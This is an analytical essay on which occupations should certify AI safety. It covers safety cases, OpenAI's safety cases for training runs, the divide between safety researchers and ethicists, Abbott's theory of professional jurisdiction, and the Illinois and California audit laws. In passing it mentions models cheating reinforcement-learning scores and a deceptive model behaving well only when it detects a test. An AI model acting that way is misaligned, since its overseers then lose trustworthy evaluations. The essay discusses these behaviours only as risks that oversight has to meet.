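Safety engineers use a standard form of argument called a safety case, which presents structured reasoning and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to Fearnley and Habli, the safety case began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago and is now established practice in several industries, especially transport and energy. Its use for AI is much newer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for "frontier" models, the most capable ones, as nascent.

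*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes the parts of an assurance case. The claim that its author wants to establish is at the top, and the evidence is at the bottom. An argument connects them through smaller claims, and each step depends on assumptions that the author has to state. For example, if an infrared camera detects workers who come near a machine, the argument assumes that their body heat shows through their clothes. A thick enough coat would make that assumption false, even if the camera worked perfectly.

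The claim in a safety case for the hiring assistant might be that it is acceptably safe for ranking applications at one named employer. One branch of the argument would be that the model can't reach anything but the application files, with failed attempts to make it do so as evidence. Another would be that the gap between its rankings of men and women stays below an agreed limit. Both might rest on the assumption that a recruiter also reads a sample of the rejected applications. If the employer then dismisses its recruiters, the case no longer supports the claim, even though the model is unchanged.

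Judging this kind of argument takes more than checking compliance. Adler and Klaes explain that under an ordinary standard, an auditor can confirm that a manufacturer produced every required document, but why those documents show that a machine is safe remains implicit. The reason may depend on assumptions that AI doesn't fit, such as that safety functions are fairly simple. The strictest level in the standards they discuss allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times it is needed, but when they wrote, AI models for common classification tasks typically made mistakes between once in ten and once in a thousand times.

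A safety case brings back the need for inference, which a checklist removes. It takes skill to notice what a safety argument depends on, for example that an argument about a camera depends on a worker's coat. A group with an accepted claim to that skill would have a strong position, and several groups have some basis for claiming it. Safety engineers know how safety cases are structured. Safety researchers know how a model could defeat the argument, for instance by behaving well only in tests. Auditors know how to check that the evidence is genuine, and ethicists can ask whose injuries the top-level claim leaves out. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes developers responsible for explaining why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

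OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to an earlier stage. A safety case usually supports a decision to put a system into use, but here the model is still being trained, and part of the danger is what it might do inside the company's own computers. OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a score for each attempt at a task, and it sometimes learns to cheat the scoring. OpenAI aspires to make the documentation a safety case, but concedes that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match because each new level of ability brings its own complexity.

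*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes who would prepare and check a safety case. The case covers how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Another member of the team then writes a dissenting report looking for flaws, which the training team must answer. Senior research and safety leaders review the result, and auditors get enough access to verify the claims. On 18 November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that such requirements were slowing its releases.

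Under this arrangement, company staff write the argument, attack it and approve it, in a form that another occupation developed. Outsiders can check it only with the access the company gives them. thezvi wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought they'd be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI really carried them out, which seems reasonable. The dissenting report is a sensible protection against a careless argument, and many professions have nothing like it.

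Having a colleague challenge the safety case gives less protection when its argument is narrow. If the top claim says only that the model won't escape or deceive its trainers, the colleague could attack every step without asking about women missing from a shortlist. Fearnley and Habli hope that the wider meaning of "safety" will make safety cases clearer, because writers will have to say which harms they mean and for whom they have reduced them. This would at least make an omission visible, though somebody would still have to care about it.

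### Safety researchers and ethicists

Safety researchers and ethicists disagree partly about what kind of property safety is, though both complain that too little money goes into preventing harm from AI.

Ethicists argue that whether an AI system is safe isn't a purely technical question. A model harms people through the institution that uses it, so nobody can discover the harm by studying the model alone. The hiring assistant's three-point gap matters a great deal if the people the assistant ranks low never hear from a human being, but it might hardly matter if the employer interviews everyone and uses the ranking only to schedule the interviews. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgment, so technical skill gives nobody special authority to make it. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, whom Fearnley and Habli quote, took a similar position in *Science* in 2023, arguing that making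 advanced AI safe includes reducing the risks to human rights, social justice and democracy.

A safety researcher can accept most of this and still object that a demand for justice doesn't specify any change to a model's training. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. The philosopher John Tasioulas, who directed an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, raised a related worry after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, complaining that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Ethicists have a good answer in cases like the hiring assistant, where a gap in shortlisting is as easy to count as a successful break-in, but a weaker one when the complaint is that a technology erodes democracy.

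Safety researchers argue from the size of the possible harm. A company whose model produces a biased shortlist can correct the model and compensate the applicants, but nobody could learn this way from a disaster that killed most of humanity, and there are no earlier cases to count. A model capable of deception might also pass a test because it detected that it was being tested. Safety researchers therefore want methods that don't depend only on behaviour. Some study a model's internal computations. Others work on how people could supervise a system more capable than they are, for example by having two copies of a model argue before a human judge, who may be able to tell which side won even if she couldn't have found the answer herself.

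Critics reply that attention to unlikely future disasters takes money and talent away from harm that is already happening, much of it to people with little power. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Harding and Kirk-Giannini raise a different objection, that the line between the two kinds of harm is artificial. A language model produces hate speech and instructions for a bomb because both were in the text it learned from. They also argue that the line is unfair, because two teams could run similar experiments on a current model and only the team that mentioned future catastrophes would count as doing safety research.

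This second objection is persuasive about current models, but safety researchers could answer that problems with the same cause can need different methods. Smoking causes both coughs and cancer, but doctors treat them differently. Testing whether a model hides its abilities takes different skills from testing whether it selects people for job interviews fairly, even if the same training produced both problems.

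Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that adopting the harm view would prevent more harm. They imagine a research community that ranks projects only by how much harm each would prevent, and compare it with communities that favour work on catastrophes or engineering methods. The unrestricted community does best because it rejects no useful project in advance. They suspect that work on catastrophes isn't the most valuable, but if it is, this community will still prioritise it. But their argument assumes that the community can tell which projects would prevent the most harm. Real funders have to compare a measured bias in hiring with a disaster that may never happen, and they have no agreed way to do it. A separate budget for extreme risks may be crude, but it protects work whose value is hard to demonstrate beforehand. The same reasoning would justify a separate budget for ethicists whenever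 catastrophes dominate the discussion.

The quarrel matters more if the two groups rarely work together, and Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how often they do. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on AI and language technology, from 2020 to 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. A paper that matched only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and about a tenth matched both. They built a network of researchers with at least two papers, linking those who had written together. They report that 83.1 per cent of these links were between members of the same camp. If two camps of roughly equal size paired at random, about half would be.

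The 83.1 per cent figure probably describes only the more specialised half of the field. In the network, 51 per cent of authors were mixed, meaning that their papers matched terms from both lists, and the count appears to ignore every tie to them. The separate figures, 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors, combine to exactly 83.1 per cent when those ties are left out. Keywords are also a rough guide to what people work on. One passing mention of fairness could make a safety researcher mixed, and two people who study the same fault under different names could be placed in opposite groups.

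The study's other main finding is that a few people account for most of the links between the camps. In the abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections to 5 per cent of papers. In the detailed results, however, the 5 per cent are the best-connected authors, who lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between the camps. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5 per cent of authors still lay on 86.4 per cent of these routes. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people write with a great many others.

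A more modest but more trustworthy result is that 16.9 per cent of the pairs of safety and ethics authors were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. The two groups are therefore divided, but less completely than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests. The study also left out journals, company reports and preprints (papers posted before peer review), where much influential safety research appears. And people who never write together may still read one another's work.

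### One task or several

Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist whom Fearnley and Habli also quote, points out that the American agency responsible for safety at work protects people from physical harm but doesn't have to prevent discrimination. AI could follow the same pattern. The hiring assistant would receive one certificate for security and another for fairness, each from people who know how to test for it, so neither group would have to displace the other. An employer could see if the assistant had passed one test and failed the other.

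Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rather bring the groups together. They think AI companies shouldn't have separate ethics and safety teams, and research on social and catastrophic harms belongs at the same conferences. Yet even their broad definition of safety, which is based on harm, leaves out part of what ethicists do. For example, whether one company should have the power to sort half a country's job applicants is a question about legitimacy, and it would remain even if the sorting harmed nobody. An ethicist who accepts the definition has to restate such questions in terms of harm or set them aside. This is close to what Abbott calls reduction, although Harding and Kirk-Giannini mean to include ethicists.

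Testing a model is probably several tasks. An expert on break-ins has no particular insight into shortlists, and separate tests would require little cooperation. But the remedies can conflict. The safety researcher wants the employer to keep a record of everything the hiring assistant reads, so that he can investigate if it oversteps again. The ethicist wants the employer to delete applicants' personal details as soon as it has made its choice. Separate certificates for security and fairness wouldn't resolve this conflict. Someone has to decide how much of one protection to give up for the other and then tell the employer whether the result is safe enough, and the five parties can't each make the final decision.

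## Where claims are heard and how disputes end

An auditor, an ethicist and a company engineer may each believe they should make the final decision about an AI system, but that belief has no effect until other people act on it. Abbott describes three arenas in which occupations press their claims: the law, public opinion and the workplace. A legislature could require one group's certificate, newspapers could ask that group for comment after every accident, or a hospital could routinely call it first. A group can win in one arena while losing in another.

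### Law, public opinion and the workplace

A group usually asks the law for something specific, such as the sole right to do a piece of work, a rule that insurers will pay nobody else for it, or a ban on outsiders using its title. Legislatures, courts and government agencies all hear such requests, and they can give different answers. When American lawyers and accountants fought over income tax work, courts sided with the lawyers in two celebrated cases, in 1948 and 1954. The Treasury helped to overturn the courts' reasoning, and Congress completed the reversal in 1965. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, Abbott suggests that the answers differed because judges are close to lawyers and may restrict practice to please them. Agencies were less restrictive. A 1948 review he cites found that only 6 of 24 major federal agencies kept non-lawyers from appearing before them.

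Somebody also has to enforce a legal monopoly, and the state may not trust the profession to do so. In North Carolina, a state board run mostly by practising dentists told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court decided in 2015 that competition law applied to such a board unless the state actively supervised it. Poppe (2025) cites Elizabeth Chambliss's remark that the decision started a new conversation about state bar associations' authority to police their own markets.

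A group wants something vaguer from the public, which is for people to see a problem in its terms and think of its members first when the problem comes up. Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, quote Abbott's view that American professions first build power through public opinion and then use it to get legal protection. Nurses who want the right to prescribe, for example, need patients' support. The public tends to think in types, such as the doctor who diagnoses and the nurse who cares. Real hospitals divide the work less neatly, but a profession has good reason to encourage these types, because a legislator can hardly grant a monopoly to a group without clear boundaries.

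Workplace disputes are about who does which job and who supervises it, and the answer can change overnight if a doctor is off sick. Public opinion changes more slowly. *Jurisdictional Control of Conservative Spine Care* (McGregor, 2007) reports Abbott's estimate of ten to twenty years. The law can take longer. American lawyers and accountants held their first official national meeting in 1937, and twenty-eight years passed before an act of Congress settled who could handle tax cases. The law therefore often describes an older division of work than the one people practise.

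### Learning another profession's job

Nurses who work beside doctors for years pick up a good deal of medicine. Abbott calls this workplace assimilation. People learn a craft version of another profession's knowledge on the job, so they know what to do in the usual cases but often not the theory that explains why.

Johannessen (2018), in *Workplace assimilation and professional jurisdiction*, observed the process in a Norwegian emergency clinic and identified four ways it happened. Nurses did work much like a doctor's, talked to their colleagues, looked things up in medical reference works, and checked their own assessments of patients against the doctors' assessments in the records.

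The same thing can happen lower in the hierarchy. *The Shape of General Hospital Nursing*, a study of hospital wards that draws on Abbott, examines nurses' boundaries with both support workers and doctors. A nurse may take over some of a doctor's work while a support worker takes over some of hers. Staff shortages speed this up. If the only doctor is busy with a heart attack, a nurse who knows what he would say about a sprained wrist will probably tell the patient herself.

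The public can go on seeing a clear boundary between doctors' and nurses' work long after it has blurred on the ward, because neither profession has much reason to advertise the overlap. If a doctors' association admitted that nurses routinely did doctors' work, it would weaken the case for keeping nurses out of that work. A nurse who boasted about doing it might be admitting to practising medicine without a licence.

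Something similar could happen when AI companies and outside examiners work together, although Abbott never considered the case. An engineer who sits through several audits will learn which records the auditor asks for and which explanations she rejects, and before long he could do most of the audit himself. She will learn enough about the model to notice when a test proves very little. The engineer can pick up the auditor's skill by working with her, as a nurse can pick up a doctor's, but not her independence. A buyer who wants both will still want the auditor's signature, even if the engineer knows more.

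### Six settlements

Most disputes end without any occupation winning full control. Abbott writes that "there are only so many full jurisdictions to go around", a line quoted by Kroezen and colleagues, who also list five kinds of limited settlement from his book.

**Full control** means that one group defines the problem, treats it and keeps others out. *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people, quotes Abbott's description of professions as "carnivorous competitors that grow in strength as they engulf jurisdictions". One of the main histories in his book describes how psychotherapists took over people's personal problems. Ministers had once counselled unhappy people as part of their ordinary work, and Abbott called the last part of that history "The Clergy Surrender".

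Full control is hard for a profession to keep if it has too few members to do the work. McGregor explains that, for Abbott, an intruder's chances depend on the kind of shortage. If the profession is only short of people, it can train more and then drive the intruder out, because the public still accepts its authority. If the work has also become more varied, the intruder can challenge the profession's knowledge as well and has a better chance of staying.

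**Subordination** is the next best result for the winner, which controls the work and directs other groups that do part of it. Abbott's classic example is nursing, whose development he describes as the result of a lost struggle with medicine, according to Schönfelder and Nilsen's *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix* (2016). The arrangement can last because doctors need nurses and the hospital reinforces the ranks every day through orders, titles and uniforms. Workplace assimilation weakens it because the subordinates keep learning.

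The settlement also varies a good deal between countries. Schönfelder and Nilsen compare Sweden and Germany, which had almost the same number of nurses per doctor (2.9 and 3.0). Swedish nurses had considerable autonomy, and many worked in the community, while German nurses mostly worked in specialised services under doctors' authority. Kroezen and colleagues reviewed 124 publications and found that seven countries had allowed nurses to prescribe medicines by 2011, though in most of them control stayed mainly with doctors. Nurses seemed to get wider prescribing rights where the reform aimed at efficiency, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from only a handful of countries.

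**Division of the task** gives each group a part of the work. The parts depend on each other, and neither group is in charge. American lawyers and accountants reached this kind of settlement over income tax. It holds while clients need both groups and can tell which part belongs to which. But a client's tax bill doesn't come divided into accounting and legal problems, so whoever sees the client first can easily answer a question that belongs to the other group.

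It can also be hard to tell division from subordination. In supplementary prescribing, a doctor diagnoses the patient, and a nurse may then prescribe in consultation with the doctor but without direct supervision. Kroezen and colleagues classify this as a division of the task because each side's responsibilities are clear. But the nurse can't begin until the doctor has made the diagnosis, while the doctor doesn't need to wait for the nurse. That looks closer to subordination, even without direct supervision.

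**Intellectual control** lets a group keep authority over the knowledge while others practise. For part of the twentieth century, American psychiatrists controlled the theory of psychotherapy while psychologists and social workers provided more and more of the treatment. The settlement is unstable because people who use a theory every day soon know enough to teach and improve it, and then have little reason to defer to the profession it came from. Kroezen and colleagues find a version of this settlement in British hospitals and clinics, where a team of doctors, pharmacists and nurses writes instructions for supplying a named medicine and a nurse applies them to her patients. This version may be more stable, since nurses help to write the instructions.

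**The right to advise** is the weakest settlement. The adviser may interpret or soften what another group does but can't overrule it. A hospital chaplain can help a patient make sense of an illness but has no say in its treatment. Abbott saw advice as a sign of conflict, in which the advising group was either beginning to invade or had just lost. An adviser is fairly secure as long as the group in charge can safely ignore the advice. Once clients start asking for the adviser's opinion before they accept a treatment, the adviser has become a competitor.

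**Division by client** leaves each group doing much the same work for different people. In London around 1700, physicians had a legal monopoly of medical advice, but most people couldn't afford them and went to apothecaries, who were supposed only to make up and sell medicines. In 1704 the House of Lords decided in favour of an apothecary, William Rose, whom the College of Physicians had prosecuted for treating a butcher. The apothecaries' successors became general practitioners. Division by client often has no basis in law, and Abbott classes it as a workplace arrangement.

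A division of work by client lasts as long as the better-paid group has enough wealthy clients and doesn't want the others. When it does want them, it can try to drive the other group out, as McGregor describes in the United States. The country had too many doctors by the late nineteenth century, and early in the twentieth, doctors campaigned against midwives, calling them dangerous and uneducated although the data indicated otherwise. The doctors nearly eliminated them.

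Abbott did not apply these settlements to AI. The table shows how each might look if the parties agreed on it, and what could disrupt the agreement.

| Settlement | What it might look like for AI | What could upset it |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Only members of one licensed profession may sign a safety certificate | They can't keep up with demand, and buyers accept something else |
| Subordination | An auditor signs, and evaluators run the tests she orders | The evaluators understand the results better than she does |
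| Division of the task | One group certifies security and another certifies fairness | A change that improves one makes the other worse |
| Intellectual control | Safety researchers design the tests, and anyone may run them | The people running the tests start to design better ones |
| Right to advise | Ethicists comment on a release, and the company decides | Buyers begin to ask what the ethicists said |
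| Division by client | Large accounting firms examine the banks and hospitals that use AI, and specialists examine the companies that build it | A hospital's problem turns out to come from the model itself |

The same dispute could end in different rows of the table in different arenas, so the law alone may not show which occupation has control. For example, a law might give auditors full control of the certificate while, in practice, evaluators decide what it says and auditors sign whatever the evaluators send them.

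### Counting complaints against intruders

Lawyers left unusually good records of their disputes, because their associations kept committees to pursue people who practised law without a qualification. Most writers on unqualified practice wanted to know how to stop it. Abbott thought only one of them, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, had seen that the important question was what it meant. For *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, Abbott treated each complaint as evidence of a contested boundary.

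Abbott's English material comes from the annual reports of the Law Society's council, the papers solicitors gave at the society's provincial meetings, and *Law Notes*, a monthly journal he followed from its beginning in 1882 into the 1930s. For New York and Pennsylvania, he used the records of lawyers' associations. He read the committee reports in full and coded what he found. He scanned the longer and looser sources for any mention of unqualified practice or of a known competitor. He also included cases in which lawyers asserted a right to some kind of work without accusing anybody.

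The disputes concerned land and property, business, debt collection, wills and trusts, and appearances in court. The complaints roughly matched lawyers' actual practice. In the United States, business work was more important in the cities and land and property work in the countryside, and the complaints followed a similar pattern. English solicitors depended more on land. A 1968 survey that Abbott used for comparison put land work at about 56 per cent of the profession's productive time, against 25 per cent for court work and 17 per cent for business. Abbott acknowledged that few of his comparison figures come from the years he was studying. The match is also better evidence of what lawyers did than of what they lost, because the count would look the same if they complained mostly about the work they knew best.

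The clearest contrast was in the lawyers' rivals, which were corporations in the United States and the state in England. In New York, lawyers accused trust companies of drawing up wills for their customers and giving them legal advice. The companies employed lawyers to do this, and the bar replied in 1931 with the biblical warning that no man can serve two masters. In 1921, however, the New York lawyers had decided that a trade association could keep a lawyer on retainer but a debt collection agency couldn't. Abbott called this decision class-biased, since the agencies competed with the humbler members of the bar and also employed them.

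English solicitors were more worried about officials. The government wanted to register land ownership, which threatened solicitors' work of proving who owned land, and in 1897 one solicitor called any move towards registration "a public calamity". The Law Society pointed out with some malice that two of registration's champions, Sir Robert Torrens and Lord Halsbury, hadn't registered their own land. Solicitors also fought the Public Trustee, an official empowered by a 1906 act to manage estates and trusts. They argued that good advice depends on a personal connection with the client, which an official couldn't offer.

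Abbott connects the difference to the order in which large organisations appeared. The United States had giant railway companies by the middle of the nineteenth century and acquired big government agencies later, while in England the state expanded first. The explanation is sensible, but the samples cover different years. The English records start forty years before the American ones, when the state was already taking over work such as bankruptcy, and the American ones continue for a decade after the English ones stop. Some of the difference between the countries could therefore be due to the different periods sampled.

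Abbott said that his data were "still not really rigorous". He couldn't be sure what counted as one complaint, since a whole article might concern a single incident and a single sentence might mention a serious one, so he tried to count separate episodes. He also kept whatever name the source gave the intruder, even though an "accountant" in one town might be a "debt collector" in another. He had about 400 complaints, but far fewer appear in his tables on kinds of work because he left out those that didn't specify the offence, which were especially common in the American sources. He assumed that the rest were representative. He also admitted that comparing lawyers in New York City with lawyers in rural Pennsylvania was problematic.

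One enthusiast could also affect the figures. Mr Gibson of *Law Notes* often complained about the police prosecuting criminal cases, an issue the Law Society took much less seriously. Since the police belong to the state, his complaints may have made the state look like a somewhat larger rival than it was to most solicitors. The American records have a related bias. *Professionalism and Monopoly of Expertise*, a study of American lawyers in the 1930s, explains that most private practitioners were too busy making a living to take part in bar politics. Those who did were mainly secure lawyers, who cared more about the profession's image and status. A struggling lawyer who lost debt collection work to an agency might never have reported it to a committee.

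### Treaties and silent losses

American lawyers were proud of the agreements they signed with competing occupations. The American Bar Association reached agreements with collection agencies in 1937, with insurance adjusters and insurance agents in 1939, with broadcasters and trust companies in 1941, with estate agents in 1942, and with accountants in 1944. Abbott paid little attention to these agreements, partly because his sources suggested that practitioners in the other occupations ignored them, or at least ignored those made within a state. Lawyers in New York and Pennsylvania had to keep renegotiating with the bankers and the credit men, who managed the debts of businesses. He thought the national agreements dealt with law and public opinion and had little to do with the workplace. Four years after the agreement with the accountants, the first of the two celebrated tax cases reached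 the courts.

Work can also move from one occupation to another without an open dispute. When City of London merchants turned to private arbitration, the change barely showed up in a count of complaints. The president of the Law Society could only grumble that an arbitrator "knows about as much of law as he does of theology". Abbott thought a profession could lose work this way only if it held an absolute monopoly. His reasoning seems to be that clients with a choice of professionals would have gone to a rival, whom the lawyers could then have accused.

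Work can also change hands inside a single office. By one estimate, England had about 75,000 solicitors' managing clerks in 1939, roughly five for every solicitor, though another source gives only 30,000 for the 1960s. A clerk might have done all the legal work on a deed, but if a solicitor signed it, nobody was practising law without a qualification, so nobody complained. Complaint counts are therefore least informative about the workplace, where boundaries change fastest.

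Someone who wanted to repeat Abbott's study for AI would learn more from drafts of evaluation reports than from counting public disputes over who is fit to judge a model. Drafts would be harder to get, but they could show when an evaluator wrote most of a report that carried an auditor's name, which a count of public disputes would miss.

### Testing the theory with numbers

Schönfelder and Nilsen complain that Abbott's idea of jurisdiction gives researchers no parameters for comparing health systems. They chose six of their own, including nurses' education and autonomy, and scored reports on 31 European systems. The reports implied that nurses in England couldn't study beyond a bachelor's degree, but British universities offered doctorates in nursing, so the researchers corrected the score using other sources. They describe how countries divide the work, but don't test whether competition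 produced the division.

McGregor tried a more direct test. She built a computer model of the competition between American doctors and chiropractors over neck and back pain, using data from 1963 to 2003, then ran it forward for thirty years under different assumptions. She wanted to know how a minor profession could take clients from a major one. Drawing on Abbott, she predicted that chiropractors would gain patients if they produced more academic knowledge or had a stronger association, and would lose them if there were more doctors or doctors came under more pressure from hospital and insurance administration.

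McGregor measured knowledge by counting research summaries in Medline, a medical database. Even when chiropractors produced enough summaries to overtake medicine within thirty years, they gained no patients for the first thirteen years. Doubling the rate at which chiropractors joined their association, which would have brought in 78 per cent of them by 2033, made no difference. Doubling the number of new doctors cut the number of people seeing chiropractors by 26 per cent after thirty years, and a 50 per cent increase cut it by 14 per cent. Adding 10,000 administrators a year also hurt the chiropractors. McGregor concludes that an established profession has great power and plenty of time to defend itself.

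These results support Abbott less than they appear to. McGregor wrote the model so that more research would attract patients to chiropractors and more doctors would draw them away. The simulation can show how large and how slow these effects would be under her assumptions, but it couldn't easily have shown that Abbott had the direction wrong. Doubling association membership could not change patient numbers, because she had found no link between the two in the earlier data and so left membership out of that part of the model. A count of research papers is also a poor measure of abstraction. A profession could publish a thousand small trials of back treatments without a general theory that would let it claim a new problem.

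The model fits the historical data well apart from two jumps in the number of people seeing chiropractors. One came in the early 1990s, when the media paid a lot of attention to alternative medicine. The other came in 1996, soon after a widely publicised government report endorsed manipulation, most of which chiropractors perform, as one of only two effective early treatments for acute low back pain. McGregor had held the law and the public's values fixed to keep the model simple, so it could not produce either jump. Both suggest that public opinion can sometimes move patients much faster than Abbott's ten to twenty years, at least for a while, though the first jump was followed by a drop.

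## How governments take part, and whom the law lets certify AI

AI companies and regulators fit awkwardly into a theory about competition among occupations because they are organisations. Treating a company as a single competitor hides any disagreement among its engineers, lawyers and safety researchers. Leaving the company out would be worse, because it decides whether to release the model.

Organisations also affect which occupations gain standing. *How Professional Actions Connect and Protect* (Faulconbridge, Henriksen and Seabrooke, 2021) builds on Abbott's approach and treats firms as active participants in professional contests. Faulconbridge studied English accounting and law firms that had hired technologists to buy, install and run AI software. Some firms made the technologists partners. Others had rules against this, so they gave the technologists a different title and a seat on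 the senior management board. The technologists skipped most of the usual stages of becoming a profession because the firms needed them. An AI company could similarly raise the standing of its safety researchers quickly by requiring their consent to every release, or lower it by disbanding their team.

### Linked ecologies

Abbott gave a more general answer in 2005 by revising his theory to describe governments and universities as competitions of their own. He called each competition an ecology, with its own actors and positions for them to occupy. Professions compete for tasks, politicians and agencies for votes, offices and budgets, and academic disciplines for students and posts. Because these ecologies are linked, a change in one can upset another. But a legislator can vote for a licensing law because the vote helps her, without caring which doctors benefit.

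Abbott uses the word "hinge" for an issue or strategy that works in two ecologies at once. One of his two detailed examples is medical licensing in nineteenth-century New York. State law had allowed medical societies to license doctors since 1806, and a later law punished people who practised without a licence. Botanic healers, who followed a farmer named Samuel Thomson and treated patients with herbs, wanted the penalties repealed. Many politicians had built their careers on attacking monopolies, and they could attack medical licensing as another one. In 1844 the legislature removed nearly all the penalties. Legislators could vote for this without accepting Thomson's theory of disease, so a study of only the quarrel between doctors and healers would miss much of why the doctors lost.

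An avatar is an attempt to establish a copy of an actor from one ecology in another. Abbott's examples include computer science, which gave people who worked with computers a counterpart in the university. A computer science department competes with mathematics and engineering for posts and students, and its members win promotion by publishing research that other academics respect. They have more reason to prove theorems than to study how to maintain a bank's payroll program, even if many programmers do mostly that kind of work. The copy can therefore develop different interests from the occupation it came from.

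Abbott applied neither idea to AI, but compulsory audits look like a hinge because they offer auditors new work and let legislators act against dangerous AI without judging a model themselves. Legislators get this political benefit whoever performs the audits, so they can require audits before anyone has settled which occupation is competent to do them.

### Appeals to the public

If AI followed the American pattern that Abbott described, appeals to the public would come before the laws. Some of the most prominent appeals have come from inside AI companies. In July 2026, employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A month earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay on AI policy that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an official analysis of a Californian bill, quotes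 at length. Amodei compares AI models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He wants a qualified third party to test the most powerful models and the government to be able to block the release of any that fail.

In Abbott's terms, the comparison with aeroplanes is a proposed classification, and it favours some occupations over others. Amodei lists four risks to test for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Safety researchers study all four, but an ethicist who studies biased hiring would have no part in such a test.

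The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the California bill, also used public opinion to argue for independent assessors. It cited figures showing that two-thirds of Americans had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively, and that nearly six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. These figures don't show that people would trust independent assessors instead.

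The order of events doesn't match Abbott's account very well. In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring audits, before Amodei's essay or the employees' letter, and long before most people could have formed a settled view of who should audit an AI model.

### Illinois requires audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI companies, but Illinois was the first state to add an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to companies with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright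 Tremaine, 2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the audit requirement.

Each company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report to certify its results. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can see the report, and the company publishes a summary. According to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

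Law firms describe the required examinations differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls them safety audits, while Latham & Watkins calls them compliance audits. The second term is more accurate, because an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed its framework even if the framework allowed too much risk. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work, and finds a similar trend in the EU's Digital Services Act. This is an improvement, because a written policy doesn't protect anyone if staff ignore it.

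Two proposals would require examiners to do more. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would have evaluators assess the risks themselves and publish any disagreement with the company's assessment. The draft Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress released the same month, would have licensed organisations check compliance twice a year and assess whether the company's safety framework was adequate. Either proposal would bring examiners closer to judging whether a model is safe enough to use, which is what a hospital wants to know.

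The Illinois law does not specify the auditor's occupation. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants already call their own professional rules "generally accepted auditing standards", so they may find it easier than specialist evaluators to show that they meet the requirement. Evaluators have a weaker role than auditors under the law. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a company must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments. A company that used none would apparently only have to disclose that.

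### California regulates the auditors

California's legislators had tried several times to require audits of AI companies. Early versions of the state's 2025 laws on frontier models and companion chatbots included this requirement, but the final versions did not. In a letter that the Assembly Committee quotes, business groups argued that auditors should be certified professionals, bound by clear standards, who face consequences for misconduct. They called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may conduct an audit and how. That conclusion may be too generous to the companies, since a company that wants to avoid an audit has good reason to demand professional standards that nobody yet meets.

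Abbott would call this a vacancy, meaning a task that no group firmly controls. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that begin to fill it by regulating auditors rather than the companies they audit.

AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" after the start of 2029 without registering with California's Government Operations Agency (enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must pay a fee, describe its services and standards, and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The law does not require an examination, degree or licence. The people who conduct an audit must collectively have the necessary skills, but in practice the auditor is the first to judge whether they do.

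The rules on independence are more specific. An auditor can't examine a system it helped to design or operate. Nobody working on the audit may negotiate for a job with the company until the audit is over. The auditor also can't assign someone who worked for the company in the previous twelve months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version would have barred the auditor from accepting employment with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law omits this ban, so an auditor can negotiate for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

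Registration fees could keep small auditors out. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law limits fees to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If that cost stayed the same and fifty auditors covered it equally through fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but a small group of safety researchers might not be able to. The agency could avoid this problem by charging less or by basing fees on an auditor's size.

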